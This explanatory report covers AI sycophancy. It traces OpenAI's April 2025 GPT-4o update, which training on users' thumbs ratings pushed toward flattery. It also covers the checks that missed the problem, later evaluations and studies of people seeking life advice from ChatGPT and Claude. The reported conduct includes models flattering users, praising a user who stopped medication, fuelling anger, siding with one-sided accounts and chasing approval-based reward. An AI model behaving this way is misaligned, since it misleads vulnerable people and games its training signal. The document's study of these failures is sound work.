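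Complaints began at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a reply that called a gag gift based on excrement "genius". In a more worrying case, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly congratulated them on taking control of their life.

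OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Willison compared the two versions and found that the old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". He at first blamed the old line, but OpenAI later confirmed that it had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a stopgap because, as the newsletter Interconnects pointed out, OpenAI had also changed the model's weights.

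On Monday 28 April OpenAI began replacing the model with an earlier version, a change that took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that free users had the earlier version back and paying users would have it later that day (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a much fuller one on 2 May.

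The version that the April update replaced had a similar fault. OpenAI called the update HH internally and the earlier version, from late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI restored GG rather than an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. HH seems to have made an existing problem so obvious that users laughed at it.

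### How the update was trained

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. It first trains the model to imitate good answers from people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the updated model behaves.

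The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to want it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

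R = (1 − w)P + wT,

where P is the score from the primary signal, T is the score from users' thumbs and w is the weight on the thumbs. A user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on T, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on P and 0.9 on T. With no weight on the thumbs, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes as soon as w passes one third, although the primary signal still prefers the frank answer as strongly as before. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, and they are certainly more complicated than this.

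Another weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is that the person rating the answer is usually the one who asked the question. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in it, unlike a stranger who reads the plan and compares two replies. Interconnects argues that having users rate answers to their own questions probably encourages sycophancy.

OpenAI's "early assessment" did not blame the sycophancy on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It said that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model too sycophantic in combination. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which the teams that examined HH found that they had given too much weight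 to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### What each check measured

The update went through several kinds of check before its release, and OpenAI's account of them is unusually detailed.

OpenAI's general evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was preparing a test but had not finished it.

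OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A person who wants approval for a rash decision is not malicious and may never mention either subject. OpenAI measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

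OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had encouraged. A model trained too heavily to win users' approval should be expected to score well on it.

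The test may even have correctly measured what most users liked. The people who complained after the launch were OpenAI's most vocal users, and people probably enjoy receiving one compliment more than seeing thousands of similar ones together on social media.

Only the least formal check picked up the problem. Before each launch, experienced staff talk with the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off, and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true, since a team can discuss a problem without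 recording it in a formal review, but they leave different impressions of how much the decision-makers knew.

OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few expert testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. The decision is easier to understand from the company's position, because staff who dislike a new tone are often just used to the old one, but nobody had a measurement that could show whether this explained the testers' unease.

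### Why flattery does more harm in personal advice

If an assistant praises a broken program, the programmer can find out by running it and loses a few minutes. Approving insecure code can do more damage, because the code may run well until somebody attacks it. A person who asks whether to leave a marriage or confront an employer can't test the advice this way. The results may take months to appear, and the person will never learn how the other choice would have gone.

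The assistant also gets only one side of the story. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister supplies all the facts, usually while angry, and often wants to hear that the sister is at fault. A friend might know the sister or remember the last quarrel. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the April model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Conversations about code usually involve few such feelings for a model to reinforce.

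The difference also affects training. A programmer can test code before rating it, so a thumbs-up is some evidence that the code works. People rate advice about a marriage long before anyone knows whether it was good, so their ratings mostly reflect how it felt to read. As people bring more personal questions to an assistant, their ratings therefore probably become a worse guide to quality, even if the rating system stays the same. OpenAI came close to making this point in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

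According to the same statement, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A change to its default personality reaches all of them within a day or two, so a version that is too agreeable can mislead far more people than a friend who always agrees.

### Whether OpenAI could have known

OpenAI described deeply personal advice as "something we didn't see as much even a year ago" and said that this use had not been a primary focus at the time. It gave no figure for the share of conversations in which users sought such advice in either year. The use may well have been less common a year earlier, but how much of it OpenAI saw depended on what it looked for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

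People had confided in a chatbot almost sixty years earlier. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It matched patterns in what a person typed and turned them into replies, often questions, without understanding any of it. *Weizenbaum's secretary* quotes Weizenbaum's 1967 account of his secretary trying the program. She had watched him work on it and knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". One secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence for that conclusion, and she was not asking ELIZA for advice. Her request does show that a person may treat a conversation with a program as private while knowing that it is a program.

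In 2020 one of the customers for OpenAI's API was Replika, an app in which people created artificial friends. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested OpenAI's model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over whether to allow such uses. Some thought them risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger said that some harm to users was foreseen.

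In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, discussed "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", meaning people treating the model as human and coming to depend on it. During early tests, some people had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances seemed benign but needed further study. It also warned that a model that remembers personal details could encourage over-reliance.

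The warning had little practical effect. More than 100 outside red-teamers had tested GPT-4o, and for several other risks the report describes a safeguard and a measured result. It gives no safeguard or measured result for emotional reliance, which it covers in a separate discussion of effects on society. OpenAI also expected the danger to come largely from GPT-4o's humanlike voice, but the flattery of April 2025 appeared in text.

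*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, appeared in March 2025, a month before the update. The researchers ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them, to look for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and requests for emotional support. They focused on users of ChatGPT's voice mode and compared the heaviest users with a random sample. Most of the heavy users showed such signs rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

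The team also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies. Both the heavy users and the random sample said ChatGPT had supported them in difficult emotional situations, but only a minority considered it a friend. The survey cannot show how common these views were among all users, because people chose whether to answer and it reached only voice users who also used the website.

The randomised trial in the same project lasted 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, 981 of whom completed the trial, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, practical or with no set topic). The full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers more than 300,000 messages.

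On average, participants ended the trial less lonely but socialising less. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. Heavy use may not have caused these differences, because the researchers did not assign people to it and lonely people may simply talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. At equal lengths of use, people given personal topics reported more loneliness but less dependence than those with no set topic, and voice users did somewhat better than text users.

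In light of the findings, the safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that OpenAI set the idea aside until months later, when reports of severe effects on some users had emerged.

In its account of the April update, OpenAI said it had research under way on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's habit of reflecting a user's mood and views. It admitted that this work was not yet part of how it decided whether to launch a model. Personal advice was therefore an unanticipated use only in the sense that OpenAI had wrongly judged it rare or unimportant. Some of its staff knew that people confided in its models, while others decided on releases using tests that did not cover this use.

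This does not mean anyone could have predicted the particular failure. The system card and the March studies dealt mainly with attachment, and a model can give bad advice to someone who feels no attachment. OpenAI also could not have learned from them that a new reward signal would upset the balance of the old ones. But a test for excessive agreement would have been useful whichever change had caused the problem.

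### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

On 2 May OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, announce even small updates and describe their known limitations, and make personal advice a more important part of its safety work.

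The best evidence of improvement comes from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

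The first comparison deserves some caution, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a score of this kind, and the April update had shown that training a model to satisfy a measure can go wrong. The trials with real users are more convincing, but they give only a relative change, so a reader cannot tell how often either model flattered people. OpenAI also did the measuring itself.

OpenAI took longer to introduce tests for emotional dependence. It had singled out the problem three months before GPT-5's launch, but it released GPT-5 as its new default model without such tests, saying it was still working on how to measure the problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced tests for emotional dependence and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The scores are the share of answers that stay within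 OpenAI's policy. Between the versions of 15 August and 3 October, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 and the score for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores do not measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better and gave advice suited to the condition rather than just recommending a crisis line. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan called some of these replies "truly beautifully done". However, the model could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked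 with OpenAI found a marked improvement in simulated crises, but weaker responses to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Some of the worst cases had occurred in long conversations. Adam Raine, whose father testified to the Senate, had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide the following March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists cannot establish from such cases how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and later said it had made them more reliable.

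The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Attachment to a single model

According to Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT at once. Users protested immediately. Many found GPT-5 stiff and robotic, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

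In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some subscribers had told it they needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. These reasons call for different responses, because a writer whose working method no longer works needs notice and a substitute, while a person who misses a companion may not accept any substitute.

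In the November 2024 survey, OpenAI had asked users whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's "personality" changed significantly. Phang and colleagues reported that both groups of users seemed sensitive to such changes, the heavy users slightly more so. In May 2025, OpenAI concluded from the sycophancy episode that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Nine months after the survey, it changed the personality of its default model and removed the old model on the same day.

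The protests put OpenAI in an awkward position, because part of what people missed was close to the flattery it had been trying to reduce. A model can be warm and still disagree, but a user who has grown used to constant approval may well experience its absence as coldness. If OpenAI gave way to every such complaint, it would repeat the mistake it had made with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If it ignored them all, it would be deciding for adults what sort of conversation they ought to enjoy. It compromised by letting users choose among several personalities and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

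OpenAI announced the final withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it gave two weeks' notice and explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also probably understates how many people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

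Developers could still reach the model through the API. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the model's removal from the API. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on some users' campaign to save GPT-4o, describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, but not its training data or methods. People could then keep using GPT-4o indefinitely, and it would still be sycophantic.

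People have also been sorry to lose models other than GPT-4o. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the change "painful" and complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some may simply have thought the new model was worse at its job. But OpenAI now has reason to expect protests whenever it retires a popular model, whether or not that model flattered its users.

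## How often people ask assistants for life advice, and how assistants answer

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it did not say how many. OpenAI and Anthropic have since counted such requests, and their figures range from about 2% to about 15%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted, though some probably reflects differences between the two products.

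### Four shares

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues reported the lowest share in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by OpenAI economists and outside researchers. An automated system classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. An earlier Harvard Business Review article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it drew on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people may be more likely to describe unusual uses than routine ones.

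Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning that people started them because of an emotional or psychological need. These include conversations for interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Anthropic excluded creative writing and very short roleplay, which left 131,484 affective conversations.

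Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. This figure excludes requests for facts or general opinions.

The highest share of chats seeking life advice, 15% for ChatGPT, comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times, which reported the figure on 29 November 2026. Nearly half of these conversations concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). Other outlets repeated the figure, including Sky TG24 in *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), but all rely on the same document, which OpenAI has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the company counted as life advice.

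| Source | Share | What it counts | Unit and sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.9% | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages, from over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations on consumer plans | Study period ends July 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.9% | Conversations that meet an emotional or psychological need | About 4.5 million Claude conversations, free and Pro accounts | Published June 2025 |
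| Anthropic | About 6% | Requests for advice on what to do in one's own life | About 639,000 Claude conversations, one per user | March and April 2026 |
| OpenAI's internal document | About 15% | "Life advice" | ChatGPT conversations; sample unpublished | Reported November 2026 |

### Which comparisons are valid

The ChatGPT study can support a figure of about 2% or of nearly half, depending on what counts as advice. "Practical guidance" made up between 28% and 29% of use and, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, covers all sorts of how-to advice, from schoolwork to workouts. A question about how to exercise with a bad back would probably count as practical guidance in OpenAI's scheme, outside the 1.9%, but as personal guidance in Anthropic's. OpenAI also sorted messages by purpose. Its summary of the research, *How people are using ChatGPT*,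 puts 49% of them under "Asking", which OpenAI takes as a sign that people value ChatGPT as an adviser.

The measured share of guidance also depends on whether a study counts messages or conversations. Suppose 6 of every 100 conversations ask for guidance, and the other 94 have eight messages each. If the guidance conversations have four messages each, they make up 3% of all messages. If they have 16, they make up 11%. Converting a share of messages into a share of conversations requires knowing how long each kind of conversation runs.

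Anthropic's two figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a doubling in less than a year. The 2025 study of affective conversations included lonely people seeking company, whom the 2026 study of guidance left out. It probably would not have included questions about paying off a credit card, which the 2026 study counted. The 2026 study also kept only one conversation per user, so someone who talks to Claude all day counts the same as someone who tried it once.

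The share of people who ever ask for guidance must be higher than 6%, the share of conversations in which they do. If each conversation had an independent 6% chance of being a request for guidance, a person with 20 conversations would have a 71% chance of having asked at least once (1 − 0.94^20). But some people ask often and others never do, so the true figure for people with 20 conversations is probably lower.

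The two 2025 figures are roughly comparable. Both rest on narrow definitions centred on feelings and relationships, and both suggest that such use was a small part of the total. The 6% and 15% figures are also fairly similar in kind, since both are shares of conversations and concern advice. But relationships made up 12% of Claude's guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, compared with nearly half of the 15%, or about 7%. A looser definition could account for part of this tenfold gap. The products are also used differently. Anthropic described the vast majority of Claude's use as work-related, whereas OpenAI put about 70% of consumer ChatGPT use outside work.

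No two of the four figures apply the same definition to the same product at different dates, so the difference between 2% and 15% cannot show whether requests for life advice have grown.

### Following the same people over time

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on growth. It draws on the chat histories of 52 Americans, who donated the results of an automated analysis of 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026.

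Cheng and colleagues were interested in people who treat an assistant as an oracle, meaning an authority on personal questions that have no agreed answer. They distinguished four tasks: understanding oneself or others, judging what is right, choosing what to do, and expressing oneself. In each, a person uses the assistant as an oracle if they ask it for a verdict, such as whether it was unreasonable to set a boundary with a friend. Asking how different people might see the boundary is not oracle use, because the person is asking for help in reaching their own verdict.

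A language model sorted the conversations into nine categories. In test cases, it agreed with one trained human annotator 72% of the time and with another 74% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the model, so the disagreements probably reflect unclear boundaries between the categories.

Each participant's number of messages roughly doubled every year, and their number of oracle requests grew slightly faster, by a factor of 2.27 a year. Oracle requests did not rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written personal messages. Among personal questions, however, the odds that someone asked for a verdict rose by 40% a year, so a person who asked for one in half of their personal questions one year would do so in about 58% the next.

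For these people, requests for life advice grew mainly because they used assistants more for everything, though they also became more willing to ask for a decision. The sample favours a finding of growth, because Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used an assistant for personal matters, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, the researchers found no significant change in the overall share of oracle requests.

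Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role in which they most often used an assistant. They ranked "decision-maker" third, but it came first in their data. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI". Participants may have understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, although almost all of them accepted the analysis as accurate. A developer that relied on surveys could badly underestimate how often people use its assistant as a decision-maker.

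### Where Claude was sycophantic

For its 2026 study, Anthropic drew a random sample of one million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

Another automated check measured sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude failed the check in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

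Anthropic concentrated on relationships even though spirituality had the higher rate, because relationships produced more cases. The number of cases in a domain is

total guidance conversations × the domain's share × its sycophancy rate.

About 1,130 relationship conversations were sycophantic (37,657 × 0.12 × 0.25), compared with about 3,390 across all domains (37,657 × 0.09). Relationships therefore accounted for 12% of the conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy, 38%, but evidently fewer than the nearly 3,000 conversations (8% of the total) that would have produced as many cases. These results are approximate because Anthropic rounded its percentages.

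Anthropic found that people disputed Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% where they did not. Anthropic thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has heard only one side.

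The extra disputes can explain only a little of the difference, though. Six percentage points more pushback, each carrying nine percentage points more sycophancy, would raise the rate by about half a percentage point. Outside relationships, the rate works out at about 7%, so there are some 18 points to explain. Pushback may affect Claude more when the subject is a relationship, or the one-sided story may do most of the damage before anyone objects. (The pushback figures also imply an overall rate slightly above 10% rather than 9%, so they may come from a somewhat different set of conversations.)

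The grader was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic staff checked a small subset of its judgements by hand, using conversations users had agreed to share. Spirituality may be especially hard to grade because it is unclear how frankly an assistant should speak about someone's faith.

These results also make an earlier finding harder to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude pushed back on users in less than 10% of supportive conversations, and that people's language became slightly more positive as they talked. Anthropic found this reassuring but cautioned that constant empathy might change what people expect of one another. A person may become more cheerful because the advice was good or because Claude took their side in a family quarrel.

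### How the findings became training data

Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude sycophantic, such as criticism of its first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail. It then wrote artificial relationship problems containing these patterns. In training, Claude produced two answers to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic used this material in training two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

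Anthropic tested new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of a conversation and presented the earlier replies as the model's own, a technique called prefilling. Because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, prefilling makes it harder for the new model to stop flattering the user, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving.

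In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much the new relationship training data contributed. Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways, any of which might have reduced sycophancy. To isolate the data's effect, Anthropic would have to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. Sycophancy also fell on subjects the relationship data did not cover. The model may have generalised from that data, but a broad improvement would also be expected if some other change were responsible.

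For the stress test, Anthropic chose conversations in which older models had already failed, which may bias the comparison against those models. The test conditions were also deliberately difficult, so the results do not measure how often the new models flatter people in ordinary use.

### What a less flattering assistant would change

An assistant trained simply to disagree more often might encourage as much deference as a sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from a three-week experiment that had randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic assistant, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, and they did not grow over the three weeks.

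Flattery seems to affect whom people want to ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, some of whom used no AI. People normally preferred advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used a sycophantic assistant than among those who used a neutral one. The change had more to do with feeling understood than with feeling more certain.

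Users' beliefs about AI may also play a part. Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a real decision with a language model, which was described to them as either an AI or another person. Participants made oracle requests in 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. However, the researchers had told the model to behave like a person in one condition, so its replies may explain some of the difference.

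Of the 52 data donors, 24 said they wanted an assistant to answer personal questions with an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. Their chat histories contained far more requests for verdicts than these answers suggest.

### When advice replaces a person's own judgement

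*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how assistants' answers, including sycophantic ones, may affect the people who receive them. It defines people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Deference alone does not meet the definition, and neither does losing a skill, such as the ability to steer by the stars after coming to rely on satellite navigation.

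The researchers analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person really values or later does, they measured the potential for disempowerment rather than harm. A classifier rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. For instance, it rated the potential for distorting beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats.

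According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The overall rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, and close to zero in those about software development.

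In the worst cases of distorted action, people asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my intuition". The users had mostly sought this help themselves. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because an assistant can answer frankly and still make a decision that belonged to the user.

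The researchers also found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Approval fell below average when people appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or sent messages that were not really their own, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied. OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update had already shown the danger of training on thumbs-up ratings. These results suggest that ratings would be unreliable even if users gave them after acting on the advice.

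Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. People may have come to trust Claude with more sensitive matters, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Users may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report as models improved, which would make these cases a larger share of rated conversations.

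### How a rare use becomes a large number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so that would be about 1.2 million people every week. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT caused their distress, and it does not measure how many went on to harm themselves.

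Signs this rare are hard to count. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the people who show them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 1.08 million people and wrongly flag about 800,000, so more than four in ten of its flags would be wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why a small change in a classifier can greatly alter an estimate of this kind.

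Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. With more than a million people a week, most of the help has to come from the assistant's own replies. A use that makes up a fraction of a per cent of conversations can therefore deserve more testing than one that makes up a quarter of them.

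### Whether people follow the advice, and how they fare

People seem to take assistants' advice seriously, so bad advice could harm them. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial with about 2,300 people in Britain. Participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships, and about three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. Anthropic notes that people were very likely to follow the advice whether the stakes were low or high. Receiving advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a casual conversation with the model.

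Participants in that trial reported their own behaviour and may have exaggerated how closely they followed the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. This is only partly reassuring, because a fluent model can usually produce a plausible justification for bad advice.

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September to see how they fared over a longer period. It asked about life satisfaction, feelings of capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and combined the answers with interviews and usage records. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) that just under 70% said in March that life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. Users' well-being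 was barely related to how much they used Claude and more closely related to how deliberately they used it.

Only the capability score changed noticeably over the six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the largest drop was on a question about building new skills and knowledge. On that question, scores fell by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24, three times the drop in the whole sample, and rose slightly among people over 55. In interviews, 25% of the youngest group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people over 45.

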